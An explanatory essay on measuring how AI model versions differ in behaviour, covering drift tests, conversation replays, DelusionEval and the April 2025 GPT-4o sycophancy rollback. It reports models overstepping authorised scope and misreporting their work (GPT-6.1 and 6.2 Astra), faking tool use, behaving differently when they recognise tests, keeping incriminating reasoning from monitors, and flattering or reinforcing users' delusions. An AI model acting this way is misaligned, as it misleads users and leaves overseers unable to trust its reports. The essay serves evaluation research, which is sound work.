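Negative flips probably cause more trouble than the same number of existing failures. Deployers test their products on the current version and add checks where it fails, so new failures are likely to occur where there are no checks. This happened to the team whose reports broke after it moved to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its software relied on a format that three earlier versions had followed, and a higher average score on other tests would not have helped.

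Some flips are only noise from random sampling, and the tester can estimate how many by running the old version twice. If 15 of the chatbot's 1,000 questions go from right to wrong between the two runs, roughly 15 of the 40 negative flips could be due to chance. The tester can then repeat the 40 questions several times on each version to find the ones that really got worse.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in long conversations

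Single questions can't show how a chatbot behaves with someone who is slipping into a delusion over an hour of conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking but was not supposed to start it. The 14 opening messages included signs of mania, conspiracy theories about vaccines and half-formed scientific theories.

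Each opening message went to GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and ChatGPT's website, where research assistants copied the messages in by hand. Two assistants then graded every reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, de-escalating, changing the subject to something safer and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

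| Model and access | Negative behaviours | Positive behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on negative behaviours, but the size of the improvement depends on where the models were tested. Scores fell by a factor of 6.5 in the API and 3.3 in ChatGPT. Someone who tested only through the API, as most researchers do, would have expected about twice the improvement that ChatGPT users got.

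Most of the discrepancy comes from GPT-4o, which scored far worse through the API than in ChatGPT. Its score for suggesting outside help was 40 times higher in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT website may add system prompts, filters and a router that the API lacks. OpenAI had announced that it would send some sensitive GPT-4o conversations to other models, so GPT-4o may not have written every reply credited to it. One grader described a ChatGPT conversation that was calming for about five turns and began to escalate rapidly after the seventh. A router that switches models between messages could produce this pattern, but so could GPT-4o alone as the conversation developed.

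Averages also hid a difference in timing. In ChatGPT, the two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around turn 4 and then less and less often, while GPT-5 did so more and more often towards the end. For someone whose delusion is getting worse, the later suggestions are probably more useful.

These results are limited because each row of the table covers only 14 conversations, the user was simulated, and many real conversations last far longer than 20 turns. The graders also often disagreed. Their scores correlated at 0.52 for the positive and negative totals but only 0.09 for harmful advice, so I would put little weight on the harmful-advice scores. The main findings held whichever grader's scores Kirgis and colleagues used, including those of a GPT-5 snapshot that graded the same replies.

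#### The same API name two months later

The 14 opening messages came from SpiralBench, a benchmark that had already tested both models through the API in mid-August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues repeated those tests in early October and compared the results, using GPT-5's grades for both dates. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October the positive behaviours outweighed the negative ones, by a similar order of magnitude according to the paper. (The human graders' scores for October give a smaller ratio, about 2.6 to 1.)

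GPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates, so it serves as a control, like the shops that stayed on the old version in a difference-in-differences comparison. If a change in the simulated user or the grading had caused GPT-5's reversal, GPT-4o's scores would probably have changed too.

The API name was `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". New weights are therefore the most likely explanation. OpenAI's 3 October update to GPT-5 Instant, meant to improve its responses to distress, is an obvious candidate. But "early October" could mean before or after that date, and weekly tests could have dated the change more closely than two tests seven weeks apart.

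This is a serious problem for anyone investigating an incident from September 2025. The August and October tests gave opposite results for the same model name, and neither shows which behaviour a user would have met on 10 September. Even a test from that day would have measured the API's behaviour, while the incident would most likely have happened in ChatGPT. To be useful as evidence, a test needs to record the date and route of access as well as the model's name, and should preferably use the same product as the user.

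### How to detect an unannounced change

A tester who wants to know whether a provider has quietly changed a model has to separate real changes from the model's ordinary randomness. For the support chatbot, this could work as follows:

1. While the version is known, the tester asks all 1,000 questions twice and finds that 50 answers differ in substance. The version therefore disagrees with itself about 5% of the time.
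2. Chance would move that count by about 7 in either direction, so the tester sets an alarm at 64 differences, two standard deviations above 50.
3. Each week, the tester asks the questions again and counts the answers that differ from the first set.
4. One week the count is 90. The tester repeats the test the next day to rule out a temporary fault, then reads the changed answers to see what kind of change it was.

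Without the self-disagreement rate, the tester can't tell whether 90 is a lot. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that Chen and colleagues reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when they asked the same version again. Between March and June 2023, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed, far more than randomness of that size would explain.

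Counting changed answers works for short factual replies, but two harmless replies to a distressed user may have hardly any words in common. The tester then has to score each reply on a relevant property, such as toxicity, and compare the distributions of scores between versions. As before, the tester sets the alarm threshold according to how much the scores differ between two runs of the same version.

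#### A test that can run indefinitely

Frequent testing creates false alarms. With the threshold two standard deviations up, a daily test would go off by chance about eight times a year. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this with a method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets, prompt after prompt, that the two versions behave differently:

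new stake = old stake × (1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from the earlier prompts which scores are typical of the old version. The tolerance ε is how much difference the tester will ignore. If the versions differ by no more than that, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the versions do differ and the stake grows by an average of 1% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 300 prompts.

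Richter and colleagues tried this on three open models after fine-tuning away their safety training. They set ε to 0, so any difference counted as a change. The test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5%. For a more lenient audit of Llama 3, they set ε to the small difference they measured when they changed only the model's sampling settings. The test still detected all five versions fine-tuned on ordinary, unrelated tasks, which had become more toxic as a side effect.

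The auditor needs the old version's answers for comparison, but providers retire old versions, so it is safest to save a large set of answers while the version is still available. The method also misses isolated changes, such as a new response to a hidden trigger phrase that ordinary prompts never contain. Rare failures are hard to catch too. If a new version does something dangerous once in 1,000 replies, a test of 500 prompts has about a 60% chance of missing it.

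#### How small a change a test can detect

Kaplan tested how precise such measurements are by deliberately changing two small open models. The main test used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to measure whether a model would turn down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task required. Every model answered all the questions twice, and the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points even though nothing had changed.

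The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error. For Qwen3.5-9B, this was about 3 points when the model reasoned before answering and 6.5 to 8 points when it didn't. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 8 to 11 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. Rewording the existing questions helps less, because a model tends to answer all six wordings of a question alike. A better grader would hardly help, since most of the noise came from the models.

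Testing the same model on different servers could also shift the score by up to about 3 points. A small shift in the score of a provider's model may therefore come from the serving stack, and this kind of test can't distinguish that from the effect of new weights.

Kaplan got a more worrying result by fine-tuning Qwen on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model scored 1.2 points lower than a version trained entirely on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. If a deployer turns reasoning down to save money, a test at the default setting could miss the change that its customers will encounter.

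In an early trial of seven traits, the overall score didn't change although some individual traits did, so it is better to report each trait separately. Kaplan also calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per version. None of this work involved a real provider's update, and larger models may behave differently.

### Daily public trackers

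Public trackers apply the same idea to coding models by running a set of programming tasks every day and posting the pass rate. Daily runs can date a change precisely, but the results are noisy when there are few tasks. Suppose a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the model normally passes 60%. Chance could move the daily figure by up to 14 points either way, so a fall to 50% would be unremarkable. The noise is smaller than this if the tasks stay the same, because many of them will give the same result every day. Pooling a week of results reduces the noise to about 5 points but dates a change only to the week.

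A daily tracker of this size would probably have missed the start of Claude's routing error in August 2025. The bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If each task counts as one request, that is fewer than one of the tracker's tasks every two days on average. A developer's larger test suite can also miss faults, as Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Code did on another occasion.

Some trackers run a coding tool instead of the bare model, and the tool also gets updates. For these trackers, a drop in the pass rate is reasonable evidence of a change in the model only if the tracker kept the tool's version and settings fixed. I would trust a tracker that publishes those details, the number of tasks, and how much the pass rate varies on ordinary days much more than one that publishes only a chart of the pass rate.

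### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers also run repeated tests before releasing a model, and in September 2026 such tests stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected it to be much better at working without human help. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

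Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays the Journal's description of the model as pushing ahead without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up on a task too early.

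The improvement and one of the regressions may have the same cause. A model that has learned to keep going when it meets an obstacle will be less lazy, but will probably also be more likely to keep going when it should stop and ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. An overall score could have hidden the regression because gains in persistence could offset losses in restraint.

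OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. The system card, the company's report on its safety tests, compares it with GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays that the new model performed similarly on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the two problems that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was better than the cancelled model, but OpenAI evidently considered this regression small enough, or well enough controlled, to accept. OpenAI also adjusted the new model's refusals after finding that the model had become easier to talk into breaking its rules.

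Outsiders who want to track a behaviour across system cards have to check that the test stayed the same. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" under deceptive interactions with users. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed one called "Blocker Deception", as did OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. "Blocker Deception" could be a new test or a new name for an old one. Scores from a new test can be compared across versions only if the developer also runs that test on the earlier model.

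### From a worse score to more incidents

GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, so nobody knows whether its worse scores would have led to more incidents. The number of incidents depends on how often each kind of task comes up, how often the model fails at it, and how often a failure does harm:

expected incidents = sessions × Σ (share of sessions × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm)

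where Σ adds up the kinds of task. A test measures only the failure rate. Suppose half of the support chatbot's test questions are about refunds and half are about tracking orders, but in real use refunds make up only 20% of sessions. A failure over a refund causes an incident once in 100 times, and a failure over tracking once in 1,000.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on refunds | 4% | 8% |
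| Failure rate on tracking | 10% | 4% |
| Average failure rate on the test | 7% | 6% |
| Refund incidents per 100,000 sessions | 8 | 16 |
| Tracking incidents per 100,000 sessions | 8 | 3.2 |
| All incidents per 100,000 sessions | 16 | 19.2 |

The new version does better on the test as a whole but causes 20% more incidents. The deployer would need about 2.7 million sessions under each version to detect that increase reliably by counting incidents. Detecting that the failure rate on refunds had doubled would take only about 550 refund questions per version. The test is far more sensitive, but the deployer can't get the other two terms in the formula from it.

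Those terms can also change with the model. A deployer that sees a worse refund score may add human review, which lowers the chance that a failure causes harm. Customers may trust a more fluent model with riskier requests, which raises that chance. Good scores don't guarantee reliability. In a note added to the GPT-6 Astra system card on 9 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

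Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a new version is better at spotting tests and behaves more carefully in them, its score can stay level while its behaviour with real users gets worse. Kaplan checked for a related problem and found no less drift on the most test-like questions than on the others, but the models were much smaller.

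In principle, researchers could learn how scores translate into incidents by comparing the two across many versions. Cancellations like that of GPT-6.1 Astra make this harder because the versions with the worst scores never produce incident data. Among the versions that are released, scores may differ too little to predict much. Testers can at least match the mix of tasks in real use by taking questions from recorded user conversations.

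## Replaying recorded conversations on another version

Replaying a recorded conversation is the most direct way to test what another version would have done in a real incident. An investigator takes the transcript up to a given message, has another version answer that message, and scores both the new answer and the original. The user, the subject and everything said so far stay the same, so they can't explain a difference between the answers.

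### How a replay works

Suppose the support chatbot promised a customer a refund that the shop doesn't offer, and the shop wants to know whether the latest model update was to blame. A replay could go like this:

1. The investigator cuts the transcript just before the false promise, so that it ends with the customer's message.
2. The old and new versions each answer that message 20 times, with the system prompt, settings and tools that the chatbot had on the day.
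3. A judge who doesn't know which version wrote which answer marks every false promise.
4. The investigator compares the two sets of 20 answers and leaves the original answer out of the count.

The comparison has to exclude the original answer, which was certain to be bad because nobody would have investigated a good one. If the new version makes 6 false promises and the old version makes 1, the p-value is about 0.09, so the investigator would want to generate more answers, which is easy to do.

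An investigator explaining an incident needs the system prompt from that day, but a developer comparing weights may prefer to leave it out, as Anthropic does in its replays of conversations about suicide and self-harm. Memory is harder to restore, because the notes that some chatbots carry from one conversation to the next aren't in the transcript of the last conversation.

An imperfect judge usually makes the versions look more alike than they are:

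observed difference = true difference × (share of bad answers caught − share of good answers wrongly flagged)

If the judge catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, a true difference of 40 percentage points between the versions is measured as 28. This assumes the judge is equally accurate on both versions. A judge that misses politely worded false promises would make the more polite version look better than it is.

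### DelusionEval

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. It took 677 stretches of conversation, 589 of them distinct, from a collection of 391,562 messages. Each stretch had up to 20 messages, and the 677 stretches had 12,591 in total.

Each stretch was an example of one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, expressing romantic interest or discouraging self-harm. For every user message in a stretch, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. GPT-5.1 then scored the reply from 0 to 10 for that behaviour, and a score at or above a cutoff (5, 7 or 9, depending on the behaviour) counted as a yes. A model's result is the percentage of its replies that counted as a yes.

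| Category | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional behaviour | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claims of a relationship with the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |
| Discouraging harm (higher is better) | 25.0% | about 22% | 63.2% |

In the second row, the rate of delusional behaviour was 15.6% with GPT-5.4 and 50.3% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again, a difference of 34.7 points (95% interval 27.7 to 41.6). The rate in the original transcripts was 86.2%, which is 70.6 points higher than with GPT-5.4. But most of the original replies also came from GPT-4o, so about half of that 70.6-point drop appeared without any newer model.

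That is still a large difference, and it doesn't depend on any one participant. When Moore and colleagues left out each participant in turn, it stayed between 33.3 and 36.1 points. The evidence on facilitating harm is weaker, because that difference is based on eight participants and has an interval from 0 to 15.2 points.

The category average also combines behaviours of very different seriousness. Endorsement of delusions almost disappeared, falling from 36.7% of GPT-4o's replies on the rerun to 1.2% of GPT-5.4's. Most of GPT-5.4's 15.6% average comes from metaphysical themes, which appeared in 41.1% of its replies to the conversations chosen for those themes.

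Newer versions were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of replies, a much lower rate than its successor, GPT-4o. A model with a low rate can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had a rate of about 13%, slightly lower than GPT-5.4's, but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of replies.

The judge was good enough for large differences like these, though probably not for small ones. In an earlier check on the same 16 behaviours, GPT-5.1 matched the majority of human labellers about 80% of the time, and its chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.51.

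### Selection and regression to the mean

The gap between 86.2% and 50.3% is probably due mainly to how the conversations were chosen. Moore and colleagues ranked stretches of conversation by how often a behaviour occurred and started with the top 10%, going lower for rare behaviours. They then kept the stretches that clearly showed the behaviour. They note that one would expect a lower rate on the rerun after deliberately choosing harmful conversations.

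Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose a model gives a delusional reply half of the time, whatever the conversation. About 1 in 18 stretches of ten replies will contain eight or more delusional ones by chance. An investigator who keeps only those stretches will find an average rate of 82%. If the model answers the same messages again, the rate will return to about 50%, even though the model has not changed.

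Real conversations differ in risk, so luck explains only part of a high count. The expected result of a rerun is roughly

rerun rate = overall rate + r × (rate in the selected conversations − overall rate)

where r is the share of the variation between conversations that would recur. If r is 1, the selected conversations are all as bad as they looked and the rerun gives the same rate. If r is 0, the rerun falls all the way back to the overall rate. Incident databases contain only conversations that went wrong, so anyone who replays them on a newer model should expect some improvement even if the model is no better.

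Selection can also have the opposite effect. For the two behaviours that discourage harm, choosing clear examples would make the original replies look better than usual. GPT-5.4's gain on those behaviours is 38.2 points when measured against the original transcripts and 41.4 when measured against the rerun.

Other differences may account for part of the gap. The rerun used a GPT-4o snapshot from 20 November 2024, while the GPT-4o that people used changed several times under one name. The original replies also came from a mix of models, with 64% from GPT-4o, 8% from GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, 2% from other known models and 26% from unknown ones. Moore and colleagues add that the original chatbots may have had system prompts, memory or other context that the replay lacked. These differences could have widened or narrowed the gap. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-4o behaved better in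 ChatGPT than through the API.

Rerunning the old version removes the effect of luck, but it doesn't make the conversations a fair sample. Suppose two versions each fail on 10 conversations out of 100, always the same 10 for a given version, and the two sets are unrelated. If an investigator replays only the old version's failures, the old version will fail on all 10 and the new one on about 1. The new version then looks ten times safer, although both fail equally often. The 34.7-point difference has the same limitation because it comes from conversations that mostly went wrong with GPT-4o. A collection of GPT-5.4's worst conversations might show a smaller gap.

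Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a test in which newer Claude models continued real conversations where earlier ones had been sycophantic. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. If some of the conversations were chosen because Opus 4.6 had been sycophantic in them, the selection put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had also trained Opus 4.7 on invented scenarios based on the ways users push back, but says it can't tell how much of the reduction came from that training.

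### Longer conversations

Twenty messages are a small part of many of these conversations, so Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 earlier messages. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

In a regression that controlled for how often the earlier replies showed the same behaviour, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 points and claims of a relationship by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. This suggests that these three effects did not arise only because a longer history contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. There was no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

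If an incident happened at message 300, replaying only the last 20 messages would probably make GPT-5.4 look safer than it would have been. The effect on comparisons between versions is less clear, because the long replays covered only GPT-5.4. The true gap in long conversations could be larger or smaller than 34.7 points, depending on whether GPT-4o gets worse faster or more slowly than GPT-5.4 as a conversation grows. Privacy is also an obstacle because Moore and colleagues could not reliably remove identifying details from the longer histories and did not release them.

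### Replays of ordinary traffic before release

Developers can avoid replaying only the conversations that went wrong, because they also have the ordinary ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply from each, and has the unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. After the release, the same grader counts them in real traffic, so anyone with access to the data can check how well the replay predicted them.

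The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It compared replay with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, which covers only content that OpenAI's rules forbid. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13.

Predicting the size of a change was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2, although it did better on most of the rates that changed substantially. The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast a fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies under GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2.

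Williams and colleagues found the source of such errors with the same kind of control as the GPT-4o rerun. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, which splits the error into two factors:

forecast ÷ real rate = (GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ GPT-5.4 on its own conversations) × (GPT-5.4 on its own conversations ÷ real rate)

The first factor reflects the change in what people were talking about. The second involves the same model and the same kind of conversation, so it should be close to 1 unless the replay differs from the live product. The largest errors came mostly from the second factor. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

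Outside investigators know much less than OpenAI about how the live product is set up. If their replay has never reproduced the old version's known rate, it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more on some behaviours.

The same data show a problem for before-and-after comparisons, because rates of misbehaviour changed from week to week even while the model's name stayed the same. For the typical category, rates varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, though the reverse was true for the categories that changed most. OpenAI updated system prompts and other settings during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

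Replays are also useful for studying models that behave better when they recognise a test, because such models are unlikely to recognise a replay as one. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real or tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

#### Agents and their tools

An agent's transcript is harder to replay because the agent's next step depends on files, databases and websites that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of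 past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

To test how realistic the simulation was, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. If the imitation were perfect, GPT-5.4 would choose the simulated ending 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of them.

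OpenAI now cites results like these when it releases a model. In September 2026, it reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended on that reasoning, part of the drop could come from the monitor missing more misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's other tests also found the model better at staying within its authorised scope, so a real improvement seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

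#### What outsiders can replay

Researchers without access to private conversations can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Their estimates of individual rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Public conversations could therefore be enough to spot a tenfold increase in some behaviour, but a doubling would be hard to distinguish from error.

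Even the private sample excluded business customers, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out. A replay of even 1 million conversations is also likely to miss very rare failures.

### Later turns that the new version never writes

In DelusionEval, the tested model's reply to one message is never included in the next test. Even if GPT-5.4 would have calmed a user down at the fourth message, the replay of the tenth message still includes the escalation recorded in between, which might not have happened with GPT-5.4. A replay therefore measures how a version handles a situation that another version helped to create.

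Models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said, so replaying a conversation on another version can be a hard test. In December 2025, Anthropic said its replays measured whether a newer model can recover from an older one's mistakes. In replayed conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged 91% of Claude Opus 4.5's replies appropriate, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1, a gap of 55 points. When the models held whole conversations in invented scenarios, the scores were 86% and 56%, a gap of 30 points.

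The results of the two methods differed more for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 was at least 70% less sycophantic than Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations, but it corrected course in only 10% of replayed ones. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 37%, which Anthropic attributes to training that emphasised pushing back. Opus 4.5 may be good at keeping a conversation from becoming sycophantic but poor at correcting one that already is. The replay result is therefore more relevant to a deployer that switches to Opus 4.5 in the middle of existing conversations, while the simulation result is more relevant if users start new ones.

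Rates per reply also don't translate directly into incidents. The same replay results could mean a huge improvement or almost none, depending on how many delusional replies it takes to cause harm. Take the DelusionEval rates of 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4, and suppose, unrealistically, that each reply is independent of the others. If harm requires three delusional replies in a row, the chance that the next three are all delusional is 12.7% for GPT-4o and 0.4% for GPT-5.4, a more than 30-fold reduction. If a single delusional reply is enough, a conversation with 20 replies is almost certain to contain one with GPT-4o and has a 97% chance of containing one with GPT-5.4.

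A simulated user could fill in the missing turns, but the result would then depend on how well the simulation matches real people. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. That is reassuring for ordinary traffic, but less so for delusions that build up over hundreds of messages.

### How users adapt to a new version

People write differently to different models, and a replay can't capture this because it reuses messages written to the old model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters for image generators. In the December 2023 experiment, participants had to write at least 10 prompts to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible, with a bonus for the best results. They were randomly assigned to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3,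 or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts. They didn't know which one they had. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

Jahani and colleagues then replayed the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. This let them split the total improvement in two:

total gain = (new model, old prompts − old model, old prompts) + (new model, new prompts − new model, old prompts)

The first bracket is the gain from the model and the second is the gain from changed prompts. They measured quality by the images' similarity to the target according to CLIP, a neural network that compares pictures by their content. They also regenerated all the images for this comparison at the same time, so that an unannounced change to either model between the experiment and the replay couldn't distort it.

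| Prompts written for | Images made by | Similarity compared with DALL-E 2 users on DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not distinguishable from zero) |

A replay alone would have shown only 51% of the gain. The rest came from the prompts, which were 24% longer among people using DALL-E 3. Those longer prompts did little for DALL-E 2, so their benefit depended on the new model. The split is imprecise, however. The p-value for the effect of prompts, 0.024, implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so the prompts could have contributed very little of the gain or nearly all of it.

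The study also compared different people instead of following the same people through an upgrade, and it measured picture quality over less than half an hour. Incidents could follow a different pattern if users trust a better model with riskier work. A replay would then correctly show a lower failure rate per request, even as the number of serious incidents rose.

Software can also change the prompts. GPT-4's silent rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often because it added details the user hadn't asked for. If a product rewrites messages this way and its logs keep only what the user typed, an investigator who replays those logs will test prompts the original model never received.

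## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

In late April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT, then restored the earlier version within days because the new one flattered users too much. The update came during a wave of cases in which users became delusional while talking to ChatGPT, and many people blamed the update for those cases. There is strong evidence that it made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but much weaker evidence that it caused the delusions, and an update from a month earlier is a more likely cause.

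### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI says the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The release note mentioned memory, problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users noticed almost at once that the updated model flattered them. ChatGPT told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

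Other replies were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that when a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user. Some of these users were probably testing the chatbot, so the replies are better evidence of how the model behaved than of how many people it harmed.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that OpenAI was still restoring it for paid users, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported.

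OpenAI's staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one GG, which dated from late March. To ChatGPT's users, both were simply GPT-4o.

### Why the tests passed it

HH combined several training changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

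A simplified example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

where w is the weight on feedback.

| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
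|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If two changes each add 20 points to the weight on feedback, the honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but training favours flattery when both are made. OpenAI's real reward signals are more complicated, and the company has not published their weights.

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve updates measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave several candidate versions to small groups of users. Users preferred the responses of one version, HH, and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off and too eager to validate users, but OpenAI released it.

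The A/B test may well have measured correctly what users liked, but training had already rewarded HH for being liked, so a good result on the same kind of measure gave no information about the harm this did. A test that scored flattery directly would not have needed many users. If 5% of the old version's replies and 10% of the new one's were excessively flattering, about 430 independent replies from each would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

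### The rollback as a natural experiment

The update and rollback are a strong natural experiment for sycophancy because the behaviour changed abruptly in a product that otherwise stayed much the same, and OpenAI returned to the old version within a week. News coverage probably encouraged people to look for flattery and share examples of it, but it can't explain why OpenAI's own testers were uneasy before the launch. The change in training also provides a plausible mechanism.

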